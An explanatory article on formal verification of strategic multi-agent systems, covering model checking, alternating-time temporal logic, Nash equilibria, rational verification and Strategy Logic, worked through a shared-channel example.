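# Formal verification of strategic multi-agent systems

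## Checking a system whose parts have their own goals

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a computer system behaves as its designers intend. The verification of strategic multi-agent systems extends it to systems whose parts, called agents, work for different owners and may have different goals. Examples include bidding programs in an online auction and devices from several manufacturers that transmit on the same radio frequency. The field combines temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing change over time, with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Researchers model the system mathematically and look for algorithms that determine what some of the agents can bring about, or what will happen if all of them act in their own interest.

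### Model checking

Most of this work grew out of model checking, which uses an algorithm to decide whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formula. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France introduced the method independently in the early 1980s, and later received the Turing Award for it. The model is a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, arrows that show which state can follow which, and labels that record the basic facts true in each state. A run is an infinite path along the arrows from the starting state. Runs are infinite because the systems being verified, such as operating systems and network protocols, are typically meant to keep running indefinitely.

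The formula describes what the designers want a run to do. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic, or LTL, for this purpose. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". X p means that p holds in the next state, F p that it holds eventually, and G p that it holds always; p U q means that q holds at some point and p holds until then. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) gives G¬(C1 ∧ C2) as the formula for mutual exclusion, which means that two processes are never both in the stretch of code that only one may execute at a time. The combination GF p means that however far the run has gone, p will hold again. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all of its runs do.

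A model checker decides this by searching for a run that breaks the formula. It translates the negation of the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run state by state and accepts exactly the runs that violate the requirement. It then combines the automaton with the transition system, so that the two move in step, and looks for a loop that is reachable from the start and passes through an accepting state of the automaton. If it finds one, the path to the loop, followed by the loop repeated forever, is a counterexample; otherwise, every run satisfies the formula. The search always ends because the combined graph is finite. Clarke and his co-authors stress the importance of the counterexample and remark that some people use model checking only for this feature.

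Industry uses the method on large systems. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, an account by the company's engineers, describes a planned change to the storage service S3 that would make a read always return the latest completed write. The S3 team modelled the new protocol as a set of communicating state machines, checked the model, and removed several design errors before they reached customers. S3 has many interacting parts, but one company owns them all and wants the same thing from each.

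### What "hard" means

LTL model checking takes time proportional to the size of the transition system multiplied by 2 to the power of the formula's length. The exponential factor arises because the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula it represents. Engineers can usually tolerate this because formulas tend to be short. Many of the strategic questions require far more computation. Computer scientists express the difference with complexity classes, which group problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the size of the input, written n.

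- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It serves as a rough stand-in for "feasible".
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability: can some assignment of true and false to the variables make this formula true? Finding the assignment may be hard, but checking one is easy.
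- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. LTL model checking is one of them.
- EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time, at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.
- 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, with that exponential itself in the exponent. A budget of 2 to the power 2ⁿ comes to about four billion steps for n = 5, and to about eighteen billion billion for n = 6. LTL synthesis belongs here: it is the task of constructing a program that satisfies an LTL formula whatever inputs arrive from outside.
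- An undecidable problem is one for which no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, even with unlimited time and memory. Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that such problems exist.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, and LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. Each class in the list contains the ones before it. Whether NP is larger than P remains open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many regard this as the most fundamental question in the discipline. But 2EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no algorithm can solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time on all inputs.

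The classes in all these results describe the worst case, and Clarke and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a bad theoretical bound can do much better on the inputs people actually have. Also, n depends on how the system is written down. A system of k processes with m states each can have mᵏ states altogether, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the state graph may be impractically slow relative to the size of the program text that generates the graph.

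### Different owners, different specifications

Model checking needs a formula that expresses correct behaviour. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues argue in *Rational Verification* (2016) that no such formula exists for a system with several owners as a whole. Each agent has its own specification, which consists of the goals its owner has delegated to it, and these may conflict with other agents' goals. An agent is correct to the extent that it pursues its own goals rationally.

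One can still run an ordinary model checker on such a system, treating every choice open to an agent as one more arrow in the transition system and checking what can happen. Wooldridge and his co-authors accept this as legitimate and sometimes useful, but object that it ignores the agents' reasons for choosing, so the analysis treats behaviour that no rational agent would produce the same as any other behaviour. Their example is "sniping" on the auction site eBay, where a bidder holds back a bid until the last possible moment.

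*Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, by Roth and Ockenfels, documents sniping, the practice of bidding at the last moment, by comparing 240 auctions from eBay with 240 from Amazon. Around 2000, bidders on both sites entered a maximum price, and the site bid for them, just enough to stay ahead of the next highest offer. An eBay auction closed at a fixed time, while an Amazon auction continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. On eBay, 89 of the 240 auctions had a bid in the final minute, compared with one on Amazon. More experienced bidders bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon, which procrastination alone would not easily explain.

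eBay itself advised people to enter their true maximum early and leave it there. But some bidders raise their offer each time someone overtakes them, and against such a person a bid in the closing seconds pays, because it leaves no time for a reply. Sniping does not even depend on naive opponents. Roth and Ockenfels describe equilibria in which everybody bids late, although late bids sometimes fail to arrive: the lost bids keep prices down, and the bidders who do get through profit. Amazon's rule removes or greatly weakens these advantages, since any late bid reopens the contest.

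Field data have one weakness here, because different kinds of people may have chosen different sites. *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) largely resolved this problem in the laboratory, where the difference in ending rules alone produced the difference in late bidding.

Suppose an engineer had modelled both auctions as transition systems before launch. Bidders in either auction may bid early or late, so both models contain runs with a rush of bids at the end and runs without one. For each site, a model checker would correctly report that last-minute bidding is possible but not inevitable. This result would not help the engineer predict which site will see it. The ending rule influences bidders by changing what they gain from bidding early or late, and a transition system does not represent those gains.

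### Games on a graph

A transition system also leaves out who controls what. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, supplied the model that most of the field now uses. A concurrent game structure is a finite set of states in which all agents choose actions at once and the joint action fixes the next state. In full, it consists of

- a finite number of agents and a finite set of states;
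- labels that record which basic facts hold in each state;
- for each agent and each state, a finite, non-empty set of available actions;
- a transition function, which assigns exactly one next state to every state and every combination of available actions.

With a single agent this is just a transition system again.

The extra bookkeeping matters even when it doesn't change the possible runs, because systems with the same runs can differ in what their parts are able to achieve. The same paper shows this with two small structures. In both, a process controls a variable x, which starts as false and can switch to true once, and the environment controls a variable y, which also starts as false. In the first structure, the environment sets y independently of what the process does in the same step. In the second, its choice of y may depend on the new value of x. The two structures have the same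 runs, but the environment can ensure that x and y stay equal forever only in the second.

Take two agents that share a communication channel. In each step, each agent either sends or waits, and the outcome depends on both choices:

| | Agent 2 sends | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sends | c (collision) | s1 (agent 1's message gets through) |
| Agent 1 waits | s2 (agent 2's message gets through) | idle |

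The four outcomes are the states of a concurrent game structure, which starts in idle. Both agents can take either action in every state, and the table determines the next state regardless of the current one. Each state is labelled with its own name. Agent 1's goal is GF s1, meaning that its messages get through infinitely often, and agent 2's goal is likewise GF s2. Even one success in every million steps would satisfy either goal, as long as the successes never stop.

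Ordinary model checking is of little use here. The formula G¬c, "there is never a collision", fails, with a counterexample in which both agents send in the first step. GF s1 also fails, since the channel may stay idle for ever. Any state can follow any other, so every infinite sequence of the four states that begins with idle is a run, and a formula holds on all runs only if it holds on every such sequence. G¬(s1 ∧ s2) does, because no state carries both labels. Collisions are therefore possible but not inevitable. Model checking cannot determine whether two agents with these particular goals would collide, because the goals are not part of its input.

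### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

A strategy is a rule that tells an agent what to do after each history, which is the finite sequence of states so far. A memoryless strategy looks only at the current state. "Always send" is memoryless, but "send in every tenth step" requires the agent to remember how many steps have passed. Some models also allow randomized strategies. For example, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) defines a strategy as assigning a probability distribution over actions to each history. In the channel, strategies are deterministic.

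A strategy profile contains one strategy for each agent. Since the channel involves no chance, a profile determines the entire run. Suppose agent 1 sends in every state except s1, and agent 2 sends only in s1. The agents then take turns, and the run is idle, s1, s2, s1, s2 and so on forever.

A coalition is a set of one or more agents, possibly all of them, that choose their strategies together. Once a coalition has chosen, one run remains for each way the other agents might behave. For example, if agent 1 alone commits to always sending, every state after the first is s1 or c, and agent 2 decides which.

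To speak of rational choice one also needs preferences over runs. The simplest kind comes from a goal: agent i has an LTL formula γᵢ, prefers every run that satisfies it to every run that does not, and is indifferent otherwise. Wooldridge and colleagues write ρ ≽ᵢ ρ′ for "agent i likes run ρ at least as much as run ρ′", and define it to hold exactly when

ρ′ satisfies γᵢ implies ρ satisfies γᵢ.

The relation fails in one case only, when ρ′ achieves the goal and ρ does not. Now write ρ(σ₁, …, σₙ) for the run that the strategies σ₁ to σₙ produce. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no single agent gains by deviating alone, that is, if for every agent i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

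ρ(σ₁, …, σᵢ, …, σₙ) ≽ᵢ ρ(σ₁, …, σᵢ′, …, σₙ).

When each goal either holds or fails, an agent whose goal already holds has nothing to gain by changing its strategy. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium if no agent whose goal fails could achieve it by changing its own strategy while the rest keep theirs. Suppose that both agents on the channel always wait. The channel stays idle and both goals fail. If agent 1 switches to sending, all its messages get through, so the profile in which both wait is not an equilibrium. Turn-taking is an equilibrium because both goals hold. The definition covers only changes by one agent at a time, not joint changes by two agents. A game may have several Nash equilibria, or none.

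### Two questions in place of one

One alternative to checking that every run satisfies a requirement is to check whether a coalition can force it, meaning that its members have strategies that guarantee a temporal property whatever the other agents do. On the channel, for example, we can check whether agent 1 can guarantee GF s1 against any behaviour of agent 2. This check needs no information about the other agents' goals, so the guarantee would hold even if they were malicious or malfunctioned. Many practical requirements have this form. In their tutorial *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Dima and Jamroga (2022) describe functionality as the ability of authorised users to complete certain tasks, and security as the inability of unauthorised users to do so. Their running example is an election with a coercer who bribes or blackmails voters. Alternating-time temporal logic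 (ATL) is the basic language for stating what coalitions can guarantee.

The other replacement is to check what happens in equilibrium. The input then includes every agent's goals, and the agents are assumed to pursue them rationally. This approach is called rational verification. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) describes it as checking which temporal properties hold in a system's "stable outcomes", which most work takes to be Nash equilibria or refinements of them. Since there may be many equilibria, one can check whether a property holds in at least one of them or in all of them. In the channel example, the property could be that collisions eventually cease, FG¬c.

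## What a group of agents can force

Alternating-time temporal logic adds one symbol, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, to the temporal operators. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the members of coalition A have a joint strategy that ensures ψ whatever the other agents do. Alur and colleagues first presented the logic at a conference in 1997 and published the full paper in 2002. It is still among the most widely used languages for reasoning about multi-agent systems.

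### ATL and ATL*

In ATL, the simpler of two versions, every temporal operator comes directly after a coalition. Three rules generate all its formulas:

- each basic fact, such as s1, is a formula;
- if φ and χ are formulas, so are ¬φ and φ ∨ χ;
- if φ and χ are formulas and A is a coalition, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U χ) are formulas.

"Eventually" needs no separate rule, because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ). Unlike ATL, ATL* allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, including formulas that contain further coalitions. On the shared channel, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F s1 ("agent 1 can get a message through") is an ATL formula. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(GF s1 ∧ GF s2), which means that the two agents together can keep both streams of messages flowing, requires ATL*.

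The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ holds in a state q if there is a strategy for each member of A such that ψ holds on every outcome. The outcomes are all the runs from q in which the members of A follow these strategies and all other agents choose freely.

If A is empty, every run is an outcome, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means that all runs satisfy ψ, which is what ordinary model checking tests. If A contains all the agents, their strategies together determine a single run, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means only that some run satisfies ψ. Older temporal logics could not express what coalitions between these extremes can force. Alur and colleagues give the example of a protocol that keeps several processors' copies of shared memory consistent. One requirement was that no processor is ever permanently locked out of a memory cell. The engineers who verified the protocol had to write this as "it is always possible that processor a eventually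 reads and writes", which is true even if a can get access only when all the others cooperate. The ATL formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write) requires that a can always get access, whatever the other processors do.

### The algorithm

An ATL model checker works from the innermost parts of a formula outwards and computes, for each part, the set of states in which it is true. Write [φ] for that set. Everything rests on one operation, often called the controllable predecessor. For a coalition A and a set of states T,

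For a group of agents A and a set of states T, Pre(A, T) is the set of states in which A has a joint action that leads into T whatever actions the other agents take in the same step.

The temporal operators then work as follows.

1. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ, the answer is Pre(A, [φ]).
2. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, start with T = [φ], add the states of Pre(A, T) to T, and repeat until nothing new appears. After k rounds, T holds the states from which A can force φ within k steps.
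3. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U χ), start with T = [χ] and proceed in the same way, but add only states in which φ is true.
4. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ, start with T = [φ], remove every state that is not in Pre(A, T), and repeat until nothing more drops out. From the states that survive, A can stay inside T for ever.

The last three procedures stop at a fixed point, a set that another round would leave unchanged. They always reach one because there are finitely many states and each earlier round adds or removes at least one. They also give A a strategy, which is to play, in each state of the final set, the joint action that qualified the state to be added or kept. This strategy depends only on the current state, so for ATL goals of this kind A gains nothing by remembering earlier states.

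The channel's next state does not depend on its current one. Agent 1 can ensure that the next state is s1 or c by sending, or that it is s2 or idle by waiting. So Pre({1}, T) contains all four states if T contains both s1 and c or both s2 and idle, and is empty otherwise.

Agent 1 cannot force F s1 from idle, where the system starts. The computation begins with T = {s1}. This set includes neither of the two pairs, so Pre({1}, T) is empty and the procedure stops immediately. Agent 1 can therefore force F s1 only from s1, where the message has just got through. Agent 1's actual goal, GF s1, implies F s1, so agent 1 cannot force it from idle either.

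Agent 1 can force G¬s2 from idle, which shuts agent 2 out. Here T = {idle, s1, c}. Since T includes {s1, c}, Pre({1}, T) contains every state, so no state is removed from T. Agent 1's strategy is to send in every step. Agent 2 can shut agent 1 out in the same way, which explains the first result.

Together, the agents can force more than either can alone. Each of the four states is the result of some joint action, so Pre({1,2}, {s1}) contains all states and ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F s1 is true everywhere. By alternating between s1 and s2, they can also force GF s1 ∧ GF s2.

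### When neither side can force the result

Suppose agent 1 wants the next state to be idle or c, which happens exactly when both agents take the same action. If agent 1 sends, the next state is s1 or c, and if it waits, the next state is s2 or idle. Neither action guarantees idle or c, so agent 1 cannot force this outcome. Agent 2 cannot prevent it either, because it would need to guarantee s1 or s2, but sending can lead to c and waiting can lead to idle. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X(idle ∨ c) and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X¬(idle ∨ c) are both false.

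This cannot happen in a turn-based game, where only one agent has a choice in each state. Such games are determined: for every LTL goal, either a coalition can force it or the remaining agents can force its negation. Simultaneous choice breaks the rule. If agent 2 saw agent 1's action first, it could always do the opposite. Since it does not, every plan of agent 1 has some reply that defeats it, but no one reply defeats them all. A "no" from an ATL model checker therefore has to be read with care. It means that the coalition has no guarantee, and leaves open whether its opponents have one. (An agent that tosses a coin can at least secure even odds here, but ATL's strategies are deterministic.)

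### What it costs, and why ATL* costs so much more

Model checking ATL takes time proportional to m·ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the formula and m is the number of entries in the transition table, one for each state and each combination of actions. To get this bound, Alur and colleagues split every round into two turns. The coalition first picks its joint action, and the other agents then respond. This gives a two-player game with roughly m positions, which a known algorithm solves in linear time.

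Even with this bound, model checking can be slow, because m can be large. The channel has 16 entries, but a system with k agents and two actions each has 2ᵏ entries for every state. In *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames*, Hausmann, Humml and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work by computing in advance which sets of next states each coalition can force from each state. The algorithm then doesn't have to go through the joint actions each time it needs Pre. On large systems, this preparation often saved more time than it took, although the results varied widely with the type of system.

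Model checking is harder for ATL*, where it is 2EXPTIME-complete, partly because a coalition can no longer always choose its moves from the current state alone. To force GF s1 ∧ GF s2, for instance, it may have to remember which of s1 and s2 to reach next. The algorithm therefore runs an automaton for the LTL formula alongside the game, as in ordinary model checking, and this automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Here the automaton must also be deterministic, meaning that its current state and input allow only one next state.

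A nondeterministic automaton can safely guess when the search is for a single bad run, because the whole run is available to inspect. In a game, the future is still open. To check FG p ("from some point on, p always holds"), the automaton guesses when that point has come and checks p from then on. Suppose the opponents can interrupt p exactly once, at any time. Every run satisfies FG p, but a coalition that had to announce the guess during play would lose, because the opponents could wait to interrupt p until just after the announcement. Removing the guesses can add a second exponential increase in the automaton's size, after the one from translating the formula. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) traces the two exponents to these two steps.

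What remains is a parity game, a two-player game on a graph with numbered positions. In the usual version, the coalition wins a run if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even.

No algorithm can avoid the double exponential, and the proof uses program synthesis. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, studied LTL synthesis, in which a program must satisfy its formula whatever the inputs. Earlier attempts had asked only whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some run makes it true, which is not enough when the environment picks the inputs. Pnueli gives the example of a specification that ties a grant to a request still to come. Some runs satisfy it, but a program would have to know future inputs to produce them.

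ATL* can express whether some program satisfies a formula ψ whatever the inputs. In the corresponding game, the environment sets the inputs and the program sets the outputs, taking turns with no other restriction. A program for ψ exists exactly when ⟨⟨program⟩⟩ψ is true in this game. Any method for checking ATL* can therefore decide whether a specification can be implemented. That problem is 2EXPTIME-hard, so checking ATL* is too.

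The game in this proof can be very small, because all the difficulty comes from the formula. For formulas of bounded length, ATL* model checking takes polynomial time in the size of the game structure. However, the exponent in the known bound grows exponentially with the length of the formula, so the bound is useful only for short formulas.

### One strategy for two requirements

A group that can force each of two outcomes may not be able to force both together. Agent 1 can force the next state into {s1, c} or into {s2, idle}, but not into both at once, because the sets share no state. When both requirements are temporal, ATL* can express that a group A can meet them together by placing them under the same ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Often, however, one requirement concerns a quantity, such as energy use or throughput, which neither ATL nor ATL* can express.

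*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* supplies the missing combination. Each state carries a number, its weight, and the mean payoff of a run is the long-run average of the weights r₀, r₁, r₂, … along it:

mp = lim inf (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows.

The lower limit, lim inf, is defined even for runs whose average never settles. It is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ with the condition mp ≥ q attached means that A has a single strategy that ensures both ψ and a mean payoff of at least q, whatever the other agents do.

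Checking separately that an agent can force a temporal goal and a mean payoff does not show that it can force both together. A model with one agent and three states is a counterexample. In the first state p holds, and the agent chooses which of the other two to move to and stay in forever. In one, p holds and the weight is 0; in the other, p fails and the weight is 1. The agent can force Gp by choosing the state with weight 0, or a mean payoff of 1 by choosing the state with weight 1, but no strategy achieves both.

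The paper's larger example has two warehouse robots that must meet at the same loading bay, left or right, to move a pallet. Other traffic can block the aisle, but never twice in a row. Each delivery earns its bay 4 points, each blockage or failed meeting takes 1 point from each bay, and the robots must serve both bays infinitely often. If they alternate, each bay averages at least 1/3 of a point per step. No strategy guarantees more to both, because when the traffic blocks whenever it can, a delivery takes at least three steps and adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 points to the combined total, or 2/3 of a point per step for the two bays together. The robots also need to remember which bay they served last, because the traffic can confine them to one bay if their choices depend only on the current state.

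Adding a single payoff condition does not raise the worst-case complexity of model checking, which remains 2EXPTIME-complete. With several conditions, as in the warehouse example, the same holds if strategies have finite memory, but the complexity is open if they have unlimited memory.

### What a "yes" guarantees

If a model checker returns true for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, the agents in A can guarantee ψ whatever the other agents do in the model, whether those agents act alone or conspire. This holds even if the others know A's strategy in advance, because the definition requires A's strategy, once fixed, to work against every possible response.

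Alur and colleagues point out that if a component can force F φ on its own, it can still do so in any larger system that contains it, because its strategy works whatever the other parts do. The weaker property that some run reaches φ may be lost in the larger system, since the new parts may never cooperate.

The guarantee holds only if the model includes every action the other agents can actually take, and if the members of A coordinate and follow the strategy, which they may not want to do. The definition also lets them base their choices on the complete state of the system, while real agents usually see only part of it.

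### Is the worst case too harsh?

For some systems, the worst case is the right standard. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2024–2025) describes a dam whose operator can release water or let the level stay high. If the level stays high, a drought or a sudden demand for electricity might lower it harmlessly, but rain would cause a flood. A strategy that is safe in the worst weather always releases the water, which is what people want from a dam.

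The same standard gives absurd results for road traffic. A self-driving car would count as safe only if it stayed in a garage, because all the other drivers might conspire to cause an accident. On the channel, agent 1 likewise cannot force even one message through, because agent 2 might send in every step forever, even though it would gain nothing from the endless collisions.

One remedy is to state assumptions about how the other agents behave. Alur and colleagues give the example of a train that must ask a controller for permission to pass a gate. The train cannot ensure that it gets through, because the controller may refuse every request. Under the assumption that a controller who receives infinitely many requests grants infinitely many of them, the train can get through by asking repeatedly. It is not enough to assume that the controller eventually answers every request, because it could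 refuse them all.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* uses the same approach for a self-driving car that turns left across oncoming traffic. As *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains, the car has no control over the oncoming vehicle, so a solution often exists only once the designer limits what that vehicle may do. The specification takes the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ),

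with assumptions on the left and guarantees on the right. Formulas of this shape, known as GR(1), also escape the double exponential: synthesis takes time proportional to n·m times the cube of the number of states. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) treats the general case, in which an agent has to reach its goal only against environments that meet the stated assumptions.

For the channel, the assumption can be that agent 2 waits infinitely often. The state is idle or s1 exactly when agent 2 waited in the previous step, so the formula is ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(GF(idle ∨ s1) → GF s1). It is true because agent 1 can enforce the implication by always sending.

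But an implication is also true when its left side is false, and a strategy can exploit that. Suppose the designer writes GF s2 → GF s1 instead, meaning "as long as agent 2 gets its share, agent 1 should get its own". Agent 1 can force this too, again by always sending, because then s2 never occurs. If agent 2 also keeps sending, the channel carries only collisions, yet the specification is still met. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) identifies this incentive to work against the assumptions as a weakness of the approach that known techniques only partly mitigate. It proposes limiting the environment's memory, so that the controller must succeed against every environment that behaves simply enough. In the channel example, it is safer to assume only things that agent 1 cannot prevent, such as agent 2's waiting.

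The other remedy is to give the opponents goals. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, argue that the agents a system meets often have objectives other than making it fail, and that synthesis should take those objectives into account. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) applies this idea to a self-driving car at an intersection with two other cars and a set of traffic lights. The car is required to cross without an accident only in runs where the others achieve a combination of their own objectives that they could not improve on.

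Assuming that the other agents respond rationally lets the car leave the garage, but it requires knowing what they want. It can also go wrong in a way that worst-case checking cannot, because a claim about all rational responses is trivially true if there are none. Brice gives a game in which one player always receives 0, yet verification as usually defined certifies a payoff above 1. The definition of rationality it uses is so demanding that no behaviour of the other players meets it.

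## Formulas that name strategies

Testing for a Nash equilibrium means comparing each agent's strategy with its alternatives while the other agents keep their strategies fixed. ATL and ATL* cannot express this in general, because their formulas cannot refer to the same strategy twice. In ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ψ, agent 1's strategy has no name and applies only within ψ. If ψ contains a further ⟨⟨2⟩⟩, all agents, including agent 1, choose new strategies at that point.

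On the shared channel, agent 1 can let agent 2 choose between s1 and c as the next state by sending. No single strategy for agent 1 lets agent 2 choose between s1 and s2, because agent 1 would have to send to allow s1 and wait to allow s2. The ATL formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X s1 ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X s2 is still true, since each half may use a different strategy for agent 1. Putting both states under one operator doesn't express the property either. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X(s1 ∧ c) is false because no state is both s1 and c, even though agent 1 can let agent 2 choose between them.

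### Strategies as variables

Strategy Logic solves this by giving strategies names. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, in *Strategy Logic*, first presented in 2007, defined it for two players who take turns. The variable x stands for a strategy of player 1 and y for one of player 2, and ψ(x, y) means that the run produced by x and y satisfies the LTL formula ψ. The ATL* formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ψ becomes ∃x ∀y ψ(x, y). To express that one strategy of player 1 leaves player 2 the choice between p forever and q forever, one writes

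∃x (∃y₁ (Gp)(x, y₁) ∧ ∃y₂ (Gq)(x, y₂)),

which has no equivalent in ATL*.

The logic can also restrict which of an opponent's strategies a player must counter. The formula ∃x ∀y ((∀x′ ψ₂(x′, y)) → ψ₁(x, y)) means that player 1 has a strategy that achieves ψ₁ against every strategy with which player 2 guarantees its own goal ψ₂. In the channel example, with GF s1 as ψ₁ and GF s2 as ψ₂, the formula is trivially true because agent 2 has no strategy that guarantees GF s2.

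Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended the logic to concurrent game structures with any number of agents. Their version, which is now the usual one, separates choosing a strategy from using it. It adds three constructions to LTL:

- ∃x φ means that φ is true for some strategy x;
- ∀x φ means that φ is true for every strategy x;
- (a, x)φ means that φ is true when agent a follows strategy x.

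The third construction is called binding. To evaluate a formula, one keeps a table of strategies with an entry for each variable and each agent. A quantifier fills in a variable's entry, and a binding copies the strategy from that entry to an agent's entry, leaving the other agents' entries unchanged. Once every agent has a strategy, the temporal operators X, F, G and U refer to the resulting run.

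Because variables no longer belong to particular players, two agents can use the same strategy. On the channel, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F s1 is true, but ∃x (1, x)(2, x) F s1 is false. Two agents with the same deterministic strategy see the same history, so they always do the same thing, either colliding or staying silent.

### The formula for a Nash equilibrium

We can now write "there is a Nash equilibrium in which φ holds". Let γ₁ = GF s1 and γ₂ = GF s2 be the two agents' goals.

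1. ∃x₁ ∃x₂ picks a strategy for each agent.
2. (1, x₁)(2, x₂)φ requires the run of this profile to satisfy φ.
3. (1, y₁)(2, x₂)γ₁ means that agent 1 achieves its goal if it switches to y₁ while agent 2 keeps x₂.
4. ∀y₁ [(1, y₁)(2, x₂)γ₁ → (1, x₁)(2, x₂)γ₁] therefore means that agent 1 cannot gain by switching: if any strategy achieves its goal against x₂, then x₁ does so already.
5. The same condition for agent 2 completes the formula:

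∃x₁ ∃x₂ ( (1, x₁)(2, x₂)φ
 ∧ ∀y₁ [(1, y₁)(2, x₂)γ₁ → (1, x₁)(2, x₂)γ₁]
 ∧ ∀y₂ [(1, x₁)(2, y₂)γ₂ → (1, x₁)(2, x₂)γ₂] ).

With n agents there are n such conditions, one for each agent.

The formula is true for φ = FG¬c, "collisions eventually cease", because turn-taking is an equilibrium without collisions. It is also true for φ = GF c, "collisions never cease", because there is another equilibrium in which both agents always send and so always collide. Neither achieves its goal, but neither could do so by switching strategy, since the other agent shuts it out. To check that φ holds in every equilibrium, one checks that the formula is false for ¬φ. FG¬c fails this test because its negation is equivalent to GF c.

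With only two players, ATL* can sometimes also express that an equilibrium exists. An equilibrium in which both players fail exists exactly when each can prevent the other's success, that is, when ⟨⟨1⟩⟩¬γ₂ ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩¬γ₁ is true. Chatterjee and colleagues show that in two-player turn-based games ATL* can express the existence of any Nash equilibrium, but the translation can make the formula doubly exponentially longer.

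Some games have no equilibrium. Mogavero and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors played with deterministic strategies and repeated until somebody wins. In any strategy profile, at least one player fails to win, and that player could have won in the first round by choosing the move that beats the opponent's fixed first move.

A serious player of this game would randomize. In *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026) argue that deterministic strategies miss the essence of simultaneous choice, which is why they had limited their logic to turn-based games. Randomized strategies are hardly better for verification, because they make it undecidable whether a concurrent game has an equilibrium.

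### A tower of exponentials

Model checking Strategy Logic is decidable but non-elementary, meaning that no fixed-height tower of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on) bounds the running time for all formulas. The height grows with the number of alternations, which are changes between ∃ and ∀ in a sequence of strategy quantifiers. Mogavero and colleagues prove that checking formulas with k alternations can require memory that is exponential k times over.

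The standard algorithm represents a strategy as an infinite tree with one node for each history, labelled with the action the strategy takes there. An automaton reads such trees and accepts exactly the strategies that make a formula true. For ∃x, the algorithm deletes x's labels and lets the automaton guess them. For ∀x, it treats "for all x, φ" as "there is no x for which φ fails", so it complements the automaton before and after the guess. A complemented automaton must reject a tree if even one guess would have succeeded, so it has to keep track of all of them. Converting it back into an automaton that can guess increases its size exponentially. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind can share this conversion, but every alternation between ∃ and ∀ requires a new one.

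A game with one agent and two states shows that no algorithm can avoid the tower of exponentials. One action leads to a state where p is true, the other to a state where it is false. A strategy can then encode any infinite sequence of true and false, so quantifying over strategies amounts to quantifying over these sequences. Logicians already knew that satisfiability for LTL with such quantifiers is non-elementary. As with ATL*, the difficulty comes entirely from the formula, since for any fixed formula the running time is polynomial in the size of the game.

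The equilibrium formula has only one alternation, from ∃x₁ ∃x₂ to ∀y₁ ∀y₂. In the turn-based logic, model checking formulas with one alternation is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*. Chatterjee and colleagues call it "not elegant" to recommend restricting the syntax in order to reduce complexity, and they suspect that a better logic for equilibria lies somewhere between ATL* and Strategy Logic. Dedicated equilibrium algorithms do not use the general logic.

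### Does any game satisfy the formula?

Satisfiability is harder still. The problem is to decide whether a given formula is true in at least one game structure, possibly an infinite one. In a second paper called *Reasoning About Strategies*, Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) argued that this problem is highly undecidable, so no program could even list all the valid formulas, those true in every game.

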